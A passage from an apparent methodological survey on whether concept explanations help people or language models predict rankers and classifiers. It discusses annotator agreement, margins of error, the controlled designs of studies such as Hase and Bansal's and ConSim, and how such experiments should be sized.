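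The study could have measured agreement without giving the students any extra work. For example, all six could have judged the same 50 pairs, which takes 300 answers, and divided another 300 pairs among themselves. The study would have covered 350 different pairs instead of 600, but it would have shown whether the students made mistakes on the same pairs.

The way a study calculates agreement can change what the number means. Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, had four annotators answer five questions about concept explanations for 50 predictions, such as whether the explanation helped them understand the prediction. Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.35 to 0.80. Because some annotators skipped some predictions, the study compared each annotator with the combined answer instead of with the other annotators. For yes-or-no questions, the combined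 answer was the majority's, which includes the annotator's own vote. Four people answering by coin toss would match their own majority 69% of the time if a coin also settled ties, for a kappa of 0.38.

The lowest of these kappas, 0.35, probably understates how often people agreed. It is for a question where the combined answer was yes for 48 of the 50 predictions. If individual answers were about as lopsided, a kappa of 0.35 corresponds to raw agreement of roughly 95%. The highest kappa, 0.80, is for a question with 23 yes and 27 no answers, where chance agreement is close to 50%. Comparing the two kappas is therefore little help in judging which question people found easier to agree on.

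### How precise the accuracies are

If the 200 answers for each kind of pair are independent, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{200}}$$

where $p$ is the accuracy. Ranges calculated this way would include the true accuracy in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the experiment.

| Passages in the pair | Accuracy | Margin, in points | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two relevant, both retrieved | 90.3% | 4.1 | 86.2% to 94.4% |
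| Two relevant, one retrieved | 93.8% | 3.3 | 90.5% to 97.1% |
| Irrelevant retrieved, relevant not retrieved | 92.1% | 3.7 | 88.4% to 95.8% |

The largest difference is 3.5 points (93.8% versus 90.3%), with a margin of error of 5.3 points. So the true difference could be anything from about 9 points in favour of the pairs with one retrieved passage to 2 points against them. The experiment would have needed about 930 pairs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 3.5 points.

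These margins are too narrow if answers about the same query tend to be right or wrong together. A student who misunderstands what SimLM is matching in the Jamaica weather query may get several of its pairs wrong. If each query supplies $m$ pairs and the correlation between two answers on the same query is $\rho$, the margin grows by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of only 0.1, the margin grows from 4.1 points to 5.7 at ten pairs per query and to 10 at 50 pairs per query. Nobody has published the correlation or the number of pairs per query for this experiment, but a few queries with many relevant passages probably supplied a large share of the pairs.

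Having only six students adds uncertainty about how well other people would do. If the true accuracy of students like these varies with a standard deviation of 5 points, testing only six of them adds about as much uncertainty as testing only 200 pairs. The margin for the first kind of pair then rises from 4.1 to about 7.5 points, partly because a sample of six requires a larger multiplier (2.57 instead of 1.96). The small number of students matters less for comparing the three kinds of pair if the same students judged all of them, because a strong student would raise all three accuracies.

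More answers per pair would not fully solve either problem. If all six students had judged all 200 pairs, the resulting 1,200 answers would not shrink the margin as much as answers on 1,200 different pairs would. If all six gave the same answers, five of them would add no information about new pairs.

### When people agree more with each other than with the ranker

In the bar chart experiment, the average tau between participants who saw the same chart was 0.65, so two of them put about 82.5% of passage pairs in the same order on average. Their average tau with BERT was lower for every kind of chart, ranging from 0.23 with random charts to 0.56 with RankSHAP charts. Chowdhury and colleagues do not report agreement among participants separately for each kind of chart.

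If errors had been independent and equally likely on every pair, even participants with a tau of 0.56 with BERT would have had a tau of only about 0.31 with one another ($0.56^2$). Guessing on hard pairs could explain some of the extra agreement among participants, but not all of it. A pair that everyone orders as BERT did counts fully towards both kinds of agreement, and a pair on which people split evenly adds nothing to either. If every pair were one of these or somewhere in between, people could not agree more with one another than with BERT. Since they did, there must have been pairs that most participants ordered the opposite way from BERT.

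The tau values give a rough minimum for the share of pairs that more participants ordered against BERT than with it. Let $a_j$ be the share of participants who ordered pair $j$ as BERT did minus the share who reversed it. The average of $a_j$ is the participants' tau with BERT, which was 0.44 over the five kinds of chart. If participants worked independently, the average of $a_j^2$ is their tau with one another, 0.65. Since $a_j^2$ is never larger than $|a_j|$, the average of $|a_j|$ must be at least 0.65. $|a_j|$ exceeds $a_j$ only when $a_j$ is negative, and then by at most 2, so $a_j$ must be negative for at least $(0.65-0.44)/2$, or about 10%, of pairs. This figure is rough because it assumes that each kind of chart was about equally common and ignores sampling error.

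The participants thus shared an idea of the right order that differed from BERT's. This idea may have come from the charts, since a random chart can mislead all its readers in the same way, or from beliefs about which passages belonged together. Agreement figures for each kind of chart, and for a group that saw no chart, would have helped to distinguish these causes.

People can also reach a tau of 0.65 without agreeing on fine distinctions. Artstein gives the example of two people estimating the weights of elephants and mice. They may agree no better than chance about which of two elephants, or which of two mice, is heavier, yet agree almost perfectly overall because both know that elephants are heavier than mice. In a real case, four annotators rating a computer character's replies had an alpha of 0.786 overall but only 0.097 on the off-topic replies, which made up about half the data.

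A set of five passages can include some that are clearly off topic, which raises agreement. In the cheetah set, two people who put the medical passages last would agree fairly well even if they ordered everything else at random. One would have to calculate tau for the cheetah passages alone to see whether they agreed on anything more.

### How far people agree about the passages themselves

When people predict a ranker's preference by choosing the better passage, their own judgments of relevance limit their accuracy. These judgments vary a lot when both passages are good.

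Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues (2021), in *Shallow pooling for sparse labels*, asked crowd workers which of two passages better answered a query, for all 6,980 queries in a standard MS MARCO test set. To screen out careless workers, they mixed in comparisons with an obviously off-topic passage and discarded the work of anyone who got one wrong. In the other comparisons, one passage was always the first result from a ranker that combined word matching with two BERT-based models. For 1,868 queries, this result was also the passage labelled relevant, so workers compared it with the second result and preferred the first 65.7% of the time. For the other 5,112, workers compared the first result with the labelled passage, which the ranker had placed lower, and preferred the first result 58.6% of the time.

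Taken together, the workers' preferences matched the ranker's order on 60.5% of pairs. Someone predicting this ranker by relevance alone would have done about as well on the same pairs, far below the 90.3% that the students achieved with SimLM on pairs of relevant passages. But the gap is weak evidence about the concept lists, because the workers chose between two candidates for the best answer, whereas the students' passages could be hundreds of ranks apart and differ greatly in how well they answered the query.

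Each pair had only one judge, so the 65.7% figure does not measure inter-annotator agreement. Arabzadeh and colleagues assume that the labelled first result was the best passage, and so interpret the figure as a worker error rate of roughly 33%. Two workers would agree only 55% of the time if every worker had the same 65.7% chance of choosing the first result on every pair, but they could agree every time if everyone preferred the first result for some queries and the second for others.

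Yan, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Human Preferences as Dueling Bandits*, collected repeated judgments. For 50 questions from the 2021 TREC competition, crowd workers compared passages two at a time until only a few candidates remained, then judged every pair of finalists. A second round of workers judged the same final pairs. The two rounds shared a best passage for only 22 of the 50 questions, even though ties meant a round could have more than one.

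This measure is stricter than pairwise agreement because a few changed answers can produce a different winner. In the study's simulations with 100 items in a fixed order of quality, each comparison was correct 75% of the time, yet the procedure found the best item in only about half of the runs. Workers could therefore have agreed on well over half of the individual pairs despite the low overlap.

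Yan and colleagues attribute such differences partly to error and partly to genuine disagreement. For the question "Who is Jaffe?", workers favoured short biographies of two different actors with that surname, and neither choice is a mistake. Training can reduce errors but cannot remove differences of opinion. But in a prediction task, the ranker orders each pair only one way, so when two people disagree, one of them must be wrong. If two people agree on a share $A$ of pairs, their average accuracy can be at most $(1+A)/2$. Experimenters could use this formula to calculate the highest accuracy that people might reach by judging relevance alone. If people choosing the better answer without concept lists agreed on only 70% of the pairs, they could not average more than 85% accuracy in predicting any ranker.

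## Controlled tests of whether explanations improve prediction

Nobody has measured how well people predict SimLM's choices without concept lists. Studies of other models, mostly classifiers, have compared people's predictions with and without explanations, and several found that explanations improved the predictions only slightly or not at all.

### Predictions before and after an explanation

Later controlled tests of whether explanations improve prediction followed Hase and Bansal's design. In their study, 32 students gave 2,166 usable answers about classifiers that either labelled film reviews or used a table of personal details to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

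In the forward task, a student studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs. The student then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. The new inputs never came with explanations. The counterfactual task also had two rounds, first without and then with an explanation of the model's original prediction.

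Each student worked with one of five kinds of explanation at a time. LIME lists five features with weights that approximate the model's behaviour near one input. Anchor gives a rule under which the model very likely makes the same prediction. The decision boundary method shows a series of edits that reverses the prediction, and the prototype method shows the most similar known example. The composite combines all four. Before seeing explanations, students predicted correctly 62.7% of the time on reviews and 70.7% on incomes. The table shows the change afterwards in percentage points, with 95% margins of error.

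| Explanation | Film reviews | Incomes |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

Only LIME's gain on incomes is significantly above zero (11.25 points, p = .014). When Hase and Bansal grouped the same answers by task, only the prototype method's gain in the counterfactual task was significant (9.5 points, p = .032). Two of the 20 comparisons were therefore significant, and one would be expected by chance even if no explanation helped. But the margins of error are so wide that the experiment would usually have missed a real gain of 5 points.

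Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but by the second round the students had also seen every example and every test input once before. The study had no group that repeated the task without explanations, which would have shown how much of the change came from practice.

An explanation can be accurate and still not help people predict a model's output, as one failure shows. The model had rated a review beginning "A bittersweet film" as positive, and Anchor identified the word "bittersweet" as the reason. The edited review said "teary" instead, so Anchor's rule no longer applied and did not indicate how the model would rate the new version. Only 7 of 13 answers were right after explanations of various kinds. Concept lists do not show the effect of an edit either.

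### Four rules, applied to a ranker

Hase and Bansal followed four design rules, which no earlier study had combined. All four can be adapted to pairwise preferences.

| Rule | Version for a ranker | Did Park and colleagues follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep explained and tested items separate | Explain some pairs, test people on others | No, students had lists for the pairs they judged |
| Measure accuracy without explanations | Show the same pairs without lists | No |
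| Balance items by whether the model is right | Use as many pairs that the ranker orders wrongly as correctly | Partly |
| Require an answer for every item | Make people choose one of the two passages | Yes |

Balancing correct and incorrect predictions matters because a good model is usually right. Hase and Bansal's classifiers were right on 81% of reviews and 83% of incomes, so someone who knew the true answers could have predicted the classifiers' outputs that often without knowing how they worked. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, the same person would score 50%. The experimenters also checked that the students understood this, so the students had no reason to answer with the true label. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes the same precaution in a test with image classifiers.

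A ranker orders a pair correctly if it puts the passage with the higher relevance grade first. Park and colleagues included 200 pairs that SimLM had ordered wrongly according to the relevance labels, and could have balanced them with 200 pairs in which it put a relevant passage above an irrelevant one. For the pairs of two relevant passages, they could have chosen passages with different grades and balanced those pairs the same way. Accuracy on balanced pairs will not match accuracy on ordinary searches, because the ranker is right more often in ordinary searches, so a study should report results separately for correct and incorrect orders.

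If people could skip items, an explanation could score well by covering only a few easy cases. For example, a rule that applied to one review in twenty might have an accuracy of 100%. Park and colleagues required a choice on every pair, so their accuracies include pairs where the lists helped little, such as those where neither passage shares a strong concept with the query. Asking students how confident they were would have shown which answers were guesses.

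### When the explanation contains the answer

Hase and Bansal withheld explanations for the test inputs because many explanations reveal the output. LIME, for example, shows the probability the model assigns to each answer, so a person could predict the output just by picking the more likely answer.

People do take such shortcuts. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 undergraduates to think aloud while predicting a classifier's output from five attributes, such as a wine's acidity and alcohol content. Some saw bars showing how far each attribute had pushed the prediction towards one label or the other. These participants all used the same method, adding up the bars or going by the longest. Others saw how important each attribute was but not which label it favoured. They had to work that out from earlier examples, and they used several methods. One was to look for patterns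 in the importance scores and ignore the attributes' values, which is unreliable because an attribute's importance depends on its value.

Concept lists for two passages side by side work more like the bars that show a direction, because a student can compare the activations.

Some explanations of the tested item reveal less about the answer. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed people a curve with a highlighted region and asked which of two classes a simulated AI had assigned to the curve. The highlighting showed which part of the curve the AI had used but not which class that part indicated, so participants had to learn the AI's rule from 20 practice curves with feedback. Only some participants predicted much better than chance.

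Testing people with explanations that might give away the answer is defensible. A searcher who asks why one result ranks above another wants that decision explained, and an explanation that left the order unclear would be a poor one. Park and colleagues also followed Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition of forward simulation, which includes an explanation of the tested input.

But a good explanation has to do more than reveal the order. Students who saw SimLM's cosines for two passages, say 0.83 and 0.79, would predict its choice correctly every time and learn nothing about what it responds to. Similarly, people who do well with lists for the tested pair may be unable to predict SimLM's choice on the next pair without another list.

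In a counterfactual task, people would see the concept lists for the original pair and predict whether an edit would reverse the order. This avoids the problem while still explaining a particular decision. If half the edits reverse the order, always answering "no change" is right only half the time. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), participants made the edit themselves. After ten rounds of prediction, they had to change one attribute as little as possible to alter the AI's output. For a ranker, participants would look for the smallest edit that makes the lower-ranked passage win.

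### An exact explanation that did not help

People who must predict a model's answers without seeing an explanation may fail even if the explanations they studied earlier were perfect. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) tested this with 173 crowd workers and two models that distinguish genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People classify such reviews correctly only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 90% for the models, so knowing the subject helps little in predicting the models' answers.

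One of the models was linear, meaning it gives each word a fixed weight and adds up the weights. Highlighting words by their weights therefore shows exactly what the model computes. Participants guessed the model's answer for each review, then tried to edit the review so that the model became less confident. The explanation group saw the highlighting while editing the 20 training reviews, but no one saw it on the 10 test reviews mixed in with them. Participants made an average of 7.5 edits per review and saw the model's response to each edit, so they had far more practice than Hase and Bansal's students.

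People who had seen the linear model's weights predicted its output correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for those who had not. For the BERT-based model, accuracy was 57.1% without explanations and between 55.7% and 60.5% with four kinds of explanation. None of these differences was statistically significant, although the results for the linear model do not rule out a gain of up to about 7 percentage points.

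This suggests that even explanations that are exact by construction may not help people predict new scores. Some search engines, for example, define a score as a sum over shared concepts, so a reader can see every term for a given passage. But to predict a new score, the reader must know many weights and estimate which concepts the new text will activate, which people are unlikely to manage after seeing 20 examples.

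The editing results were more encouraging. For the BERT model, one group also saw a list of the 20 words most strongly associated with each answer. Arora and colleagues took these words from a linear model trained to imitate the BERT model. On the test reviews, which the group saw without the list, its edits reversed the model's answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 12.4% for the group without explanations. Yet it predicted the model's answers no better than that group did (55.7% against 57.1%). People can evidently learn which words matter without learning how the model combines all the words in a review.

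A prediction test alone could therefore underestimate what people learn from concept descriptions. A short list of the concepts that most often determine which of two passages ranks higher might help people edit a passage to change its rank, even if they could not predict how the model would order new pairs.

### Explanations in the model's own words

Language models can also explain their answers in ordinary prose. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested whether these explanations help people predict GPT-4's behavior. The participants were 28 student volunteers with good English, most of whom used language models often.

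In each trial, participants saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer, then guessed how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question, regardless of their own beliefs. One first question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, and GPT-4 said no. The follow-up was whether they could if someone altered them to the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. In the second phase, participants also read GPT-4's explanation of its first answer, which was either step-by-step reasoning or a justification written afterwards. Because the explanation was for a different question from the one participants had to predict, this design meets the rule about keeping explained and tested items separate.

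Hong and Roth used seven kinds of follow-up question, in sets of 100. Three language models wrote three of the sets. The other four came from specific kinds of edit, such as replacing a key word or changing "all" to "some".

| Follow-up question | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
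| Key condition reversed | 36% | 40% |
| Background facts added | 76% | 82% |
| Key word replaced | 76% | 80% |
| Stronger or weaker wording | 82% | 84% |
| All | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people anticipate the model, but the overall gain was 2 points, only about 14 of 700 answers. If the answers were independent, a difference of up to about 5 points could be chance. All participants also did the phase without explanations first, so practice could account for some of the gain. The effect of such explanations seems larger when other language models do the predicting; *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points.

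The explanations had a much larger effect on confidence, which rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5, while participants got hardly any more predictions right. Their written comments suggest this was because an explanation helped when it stated a general criterion that also applied to the follow-up, but a persuasive detail could mislead them. One participant read that mail carriers have safer jobs than some other workers, inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

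When an edit reversed a key condition, people predicted less accurately than chance, even with an explanation. The explanation usually covered the original situation and did not mention the changed condition. Anchor's rule about the word "bittersweet" has the same weakness.

### Concept explanations with a baseline

*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to including the control condition that the SimLM study lacked. It presents ECO-Concept, a text classifier that learns 20 concepts on its own and bases its answer only on how active each one is. During training, a language model checks whether the concepts make sense, and the classifier revises those that do not.

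In the human test, 24 people first classified texts without any explanation. They then saw one method's explanations of the same texts and predicted the model's output. The texts were 20 beer reviews, labelled as positive or not, and 20 news articles in four categories.

| Explanation | Beer reviews | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 70.8% |
| Concept-Shap | 83.3% | 78.3% |
| ProtoTEx | 95.0% | 78.3% |
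| Cockatiel | 96.7% | 83.3% |
| ECO-Concept | 98.3% | 86.7% |

The gains of 17.5 and 15.9 points with ECO-Concept are much larger than most of those in the other experiments. Three people judged each text, so each accuracy with an explanation is based on 60 answers. That is enough to rule out chance as the cause of the gain on beer reviews, at least for these 20 texts, but not to distinguish the better methods from one another. Practice and the change of question between the two rounds may have contributed to the gains, though probably not much on the beer reviews, because people with Concept-Shap went through the same two rounds and improved by only 2.5 points.

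The participants must have learned something from the explanations of the beer reviews. Sun and colleagues chose texts on which each model was right 80% to 90% of the time, so someone who always gave the true label would have scored at most 90%. People who scored 98.3% must have predicted most of the model's mistakes.

However, participants may have predicted the classifier's output by arithmetic. The explanations covered the tested texts and showed how much each concept contributed to each possible answer. In ECO-Concept, these contributions add up to the output, so a participant could predict it by seeing which answer had the larger total, much as *CoAX* participants added up their bars. The experiment therefore shows that concept explanations can greatly improve predictions when people have them for the item in question. It doesn't show whether people understood the concepts or could predict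 the classifier's output on a new text.

Confidence hardly changed, going from 4.52 to 4.45 on beer reviews and from 4.44 to 4.55 on news. The opposite happened with GPT-4's explanations, where confidence rose but accuracy barely did, so people's confidence is a poor guide to how much an explanation has helped them.

### How accurate an explanation has to be

Contributions in ECO-Concept are exact, but SimLM's concept lists are approximate, so it matters whether people can use an approximate explanation well. Baer and colleagues tested this in a preregistered study with 200 participants. They had invented both the curves and the AI's rule, so they knew exactly which region mattered. They made the highlighting overlap with that region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, with a separate group of participants for each level.

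Accuracy on 20 test curves was lower at 70% overlap than at 100%, but did not fall further at 55%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. People may tolerate small errors in an explanation but not large ones. These results don't give a threshold for concept lists, because overlap between two regions of a curve is a different measure from the SAE's reconstruction error of 19%.

The averages also hid a split between people who worked out the rule and people who didn't. Less accurate highlighting reduced the number who worked it out, while the rest were close to guessing however accurate the highlighting was. A group average of 75% can mean that everyone is right three times out of four, or that half the group understands the rule and the other half is guessing. Park and colleagues give only averages over six students, though averages above 90% leave little room for any student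 to have guessed throughout. Some of Baer and colleagues' participants predicted well but then described the wrong rule, as did some of the people who predicted social media feeds.

### A controlled experiment on ranking

A ranking experiment could follow all four rules and still test whether lists for the judged pair are useful. It would need four groups, all judging the same pairs:

| Group | Practice pairs | Test pairs |
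|---|---|---|
| A | SimLM's order only | Passages only |
| B | SimLM's order and concept lists | Passages only |
| C | SimLM's order and concept lists | Passages and concept lists |
| D | As C, with scrambled descriptions | As C, with scrambled descriptions |

Comparing A with B would show what people learn about SimLM from studying explanations. *ConSim* has a similar learning phase before its test, although it mostly uses language models instead of people. Comparing B with C would show how much the lists for the tested pair add, and comparing C with D would show whether the words matter. All groups would see SimLM's order for the practice pairs, so they would all have the same amount of practice.

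The number of judgments depends on how large a difference the experiment should detect. To have an 80% chance of finding a real difference between accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

independent judgments. For a rise from 85% to 90%, this is $7.84\times0.2175/0.0025\approx680$.

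| Accuracy without lists | Accuracy with lists | Judgments per group |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 30 |
| 75% | 90% | 100 |
| 85% | 90% | 680 |
| 88% | 90% | 3,800 |
| 50% | 55% | 1,560 |
| 50% | 70% | 90 |

The last two rows apply to balanced pairs, where people who judge by relevance are right about 50% of the time. A 5-point gain is harder to detect on these pairs because answers vary more, but an explanation that shows how the ranker works should produce a much larger gain.

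A large effect takes little extra work to detect. If Park and colleagues had shown lists for only half of their 600 pairs, they would have had an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 82% to 90%, with no extra work for the students.

However, judgments by the same person are not independent. If accuracy varies between people with a standard deviation of 5 points and each person judges 40 pairs, the number of judgments needed per group rises from 680 to about 1,300, which requires 33 people. Fewer than 16 people per group would not be enough, however many pairs each person judged. The TREC queries could supply the pairs, since seven from each of the 97 queries makes 679. About two people in each group would then judge each pair, so the experimenters could also measure inter-annotator agreement.

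Four groups of 33 make 132 people, fewer than the 173 whom Arora and colleagues recruited for 90-minute sessions at a total cost of about $4,000. Testing three differences at once calls for a stricter significance level, which would raise the number of people needed by about a third.

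## Language models in place of annotators

An experiment with 132 people can compare only a few versions of an explanation. Designers of concept lists would like to compare dozens, varying the autoencoder, the number of concepts and the wording of the descriptions. Some researchers therefore have a language model make the predictions in place of people. *ConSim* ran more than 23,000 such tests with GPT-4o-mini for about $7, compared with about $4,000 for Arora and colleagues' human study.

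### The ConSim procedure

*ConSim* tests concept explanations of text classifiers in three phases within one prompt. The first phase describes the task, lists the possible classes and shows which concepts count for or against each class. For example, the texts may be short biographies and the classes ten professions. Each concept appears as the five words that activate it most, such as "attorneys", "lawyer" and "counsel", with one or two plus or minus signs to show its importance.

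In the second phase, the simulator receives 20 texts with the classifier's answers and, in some versions, the concepts behind each answer. In the third, it predicts the classifier's answers for 20 new texts, which come without explanations. The classifier was wrong on half of the 40 texts, the same balance that Hase and Bansal used.

The four datasets contained biographies, IMDB film reviews, Rotten Tomatoes film reviews and tweets labelled by emotion. *ConSim* compared five ways of extracting concepts with two baselines, one that treated each dimension of the classifier's vectors as a concept and one that gave no explanation. Each test had only 20 answers, so a single answer changed the score by 5 percentage points. *ConSim* therefore compared methods only under identical settings and ranked them by how often each one won.

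Non-negative matrix factorization, which builds each vector only by adding parts, ranked first. SAEs tied for second with another method, ahead of both baselines. Two older methods, principal component analysis and singular value decomposition, did worse than no explanation. Two Gemini models produced similar rankings on a subset of the tests. Non-negative matrix factorization requires vectors without negative numbers, so *ConSim* recommends SAEs when that requirement isn't met.

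Methods tended to score higher if their concepts reproduced the classifier's vectors and outputs more closely, and lower if the concepts were more complex. This suggests that simulation tests could help in choosing an autoencoder to explain SimLM. Park and colleagues chose theirs by the intruder test, which measures only coherence, whereas a simulation test would also reflect fidelity.

*ConSim* did not test people. It cites earlier work in which studies with language models tended to reach the same conclusions as human studies, but says there is "no actual proof" that people would rank these methods as language models do.

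### Answering without the explanation

In September 2026, two of *ConSim*'s authors and seven colleagues published *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, which repeats the procedure on six datasets with four newer simulators. It also adds two other kinds of explanation. The main conditions differ in what the simulator sees before the new texts:

| Condition | Information in the prompt |
|---|---|
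| B1 | Task and class names |
| B2 | B1 plus 20 texts with the classifier's answers |
| C1 | B1 plus the main concepts for each class |
| C2 | B2 plus the main concepts for each class |
| C3 | C2 plus the concepts behind each of the 20 answers |
| A | B2 plus the important words behind each answer |
| R | B2 plus a written rationale for each answer |

Concepts typically raised accuracy by only one to three points over the matching baseline for three of the four simulators. Every kind of explanation lowered accuracy for the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B.

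The reason seems to be that the simulators mostly classified the texts themselves. On IMDB, their answers in conditions B1 and C1 matched the true label more than 90% of the time but matched the classifier only about half the time. Adding examples or explanations changed relatively few answers, since any two conditions agreed on 77% to 90% of them. Even useless concepts did little to lower accuracy. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, SVD's concepts for dentists contained only words that counted against the class, such as "scholarship" and "professor", while the SAE's included "dentistry" and "teeth". Both methods led to an average accuracy of 71.2%.

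On several datasets, simulators in condition B1 predicted more than 70% of the classifier's answers with no information about it. The classifier was right on half the texts, so even a simulator that predicted all of its correct answers must also have predicted at least 40% of its errors. This is presumably because some surgeons' biographies read like physicians' to any reader and some labels are wrong.

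This weakens the evidence from the 200 pairs that SimLM ordered wrongly. Even where the labels are right, a student who judges only by relevance will correctly predict SimLM's wrong ordering if a misleading passage leads them to the same mistake. Balancing a test with the model's errors makes relevance a less reliable guide, but people who rely on it won't necessarily score 50%.

People can also predict a ranker's preference without using the explanation, by choosing the answer they think is better. This shortcut fails only when people are bad at the task itself, as they are at spotting fake hotel reviews.

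People may be easier than language models to steer away from relying on the true label, however. Hase and Bansal's students knew that the true label was a poor guide, but when the 2026 study instructed its simulator to give the classifier's answer even where its own answer differed, accuracy generally fell.

### Anonymous labels and a second bypass

*ConSim*'s anonymous labels, such as "Class_0", were meant to stop the simulator from classifying the texts itself. But the explanations that helped the simulator with these labels may have done so only by revealing the hidden class names. If the concept "dentistry, teeth" counts towards Class_0, the simulator can infer that Class_0 means dentist and classify the texts itself again.

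*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* tested this with an explanation that contains only the class names, which amounts to explaining a prediction of "surgeon" by the concept "surgeon". With real class names in the prompt, the score with this explanation differed from the score with no explanation by 0.2 points. With anonymous labels, the explanation beat every real method. Its average lead was 13.8 points over no explanation and 2.2 points over the SAE, which implies that the SAE gained about 11.6 points over no explanation. An explanation with no information about how the classifier works can therefore account for all of the SAE's gain.

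The bar charts in Chowdhury and colleagues' experiment may have helped people in the same way, by revealing the hidden query. Experiments that hide information therefore need an extra control, in which the simulator gets the hidden name or query and no other explanation.

Part of the method held up in the new study, which reproduced the broad order of the concept methods, with SAEs near the top and the two older methods near the bottom. That order also held when the prompt changed. Explanations helped most on a hard task, telling apart similar emotions such as anger and annoyance, where the simulators' own knowledge was less useful. The study recommends using hard or unfamiliar tasks, extra cases in which the model is wrong, several simulators and a control for leaked labels. Its simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason step by step, so the results might differ with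 much stronger models. Those models might be better at following the instruction to imitate the classifier, but would also be better at solving the task on their own.

In five of the six conditions with concepts, simulators predicted better from plain lists of activating words than from descriptions written by a language model. This side result is relevant to Park and colleagues' descriptions, which GPT-4.1 mini wrote. Word lists take almost no effort to make, so a human experiment on concept lists should include them as a comparison.

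### Predicting concepts in medical retrieval

*Explanations that Transfer* (November 2026) ran an automated test on a retriever instead of a classifier. The simulator predicted whether a single latent concept is active in a text, not which passage ranks higher.

MedGemma, a small medical language model from Google, both wrote the descriptions and made the predictions. To describe a concept, it was given the five passages and five queries that activated the concept most, plus two passages in which the concept was inactive, and wrote a topic, a sentence or two and up to ten keywords. In a separate prompt, it was given this description with a new text and estimated the probability that the concept was active. The active examples were texts in which the concept was among the 20 strongest.

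The two simpler alternatives to the description were a list of terms chosen by TF-IDF, which favours words that are frequent in the activating texts but rare elsewhere, and the example texts themselves. The table gives the correlation between MedGemma's estimates and the true values, and the chance that an active text gets a higher estimate than an inactive one (50% for guessing). Both are averages over the concepts, on texts from the collection used to produce the descriptions.

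| Explanation of the concept | Correlation | Active text rated higher |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | 0.440 | 73.9% |
| TF-IDF terms | 0.439 | 73.2% |
| Example texts | 0.308 | 66.5% |

The written descriptions were again no better than a list of words. Their correlation fell to between 0.23 and 0.33 on five other medical collections, so the meanings only partly apply to those collections.

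Five medical experts did much better. Their averaged ratings correctly classified 27 of 30 passages, with a correlation of 0.81. But the experimenters had drawn the 30 concepts from the 60 that scored highest in the automated test, out of more than 2,300. The result shows that people can use the best descriptions, but because the experts saw no low-scoring concepts, it does not show that people outperform MedGemma or that MedGemma's scores predict the experts' scores.

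A rough calculation shows that these estimates are far from good enough to recover a ranking. Each text has at most 64 active concepts out of 3,072. Suppose the estimates for active and inactive texts follow normal distributions of equal width, spaced so that the active text gets the higher estimate 73.9% of the time. If someone used the descriptions to list a text's concepts, with a threshold that accepted only 1% of the inactive ones, the list would still include about 30 inactive concepts and only one or two of the text's 20 strongest. It could not reproduce the retriever's scores, which depend on which concepts the query and passage share and how strongly.

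The order is much easier to recover with the actual activations. One query in the study was about the laboratory monitoring that newborns on oral retinoids need. The retriever ranked a passage about acne patients 4th and the passage with the answer 23rd.

| Concept | Query | Acne passage (4th) | Passage with the answer (23rd) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 0.183 | 0.306 | 0.000 |
| Retinoids | 0.400 | 0.375 | 0.248 |
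| Surveillance | 0.220 | 0.229 | 0.000 |
| Infant health | 0.400 | 0.000 | 0.109 |

The products add up to 0.26 for the acne passage and 0.14 for the other, which matches the retriever's order. A reader using only the descriptions could easily predict the opposite order, because infant health is central to the question and only the second passage activates that concept. But the activation is weak, so the concept adds just 0.04 to that passage's total. The reader would need the numbers to predict the retriever's error, although the descriptions help explain it afterwards.

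### Predicting judges and reward models

Other systems also choose between two items. A reward model scores a chatbot's responses so that training can favour the better ones, and a language model used as a judge chooses between two responses. *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences* (Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart, 2025) used concepts to explain the preferences of nine such judges, two reward models and people.

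They showed Gemini 1.5 Pro batches of preferred and rejected responses and asked it for concepts that might explain the choices, such as clarity or expertise. For a new pair of responses, Gemini marked each relevant concept as 1 if the first response fitted it better, −1 if the second did and 0 if they were equal. A logistic regression then predicted the preference:

$$P(\text{first response preferred})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+s_d)\cdot x}}$$

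Here $x$ is the list of marks, $b$ holds the weights that apply to every subject area, and $s_d$ adjusts them for area $d$, such as law or cooking. The weights are the explanation because a large weight means that its concept strongly affects the predicted choice.

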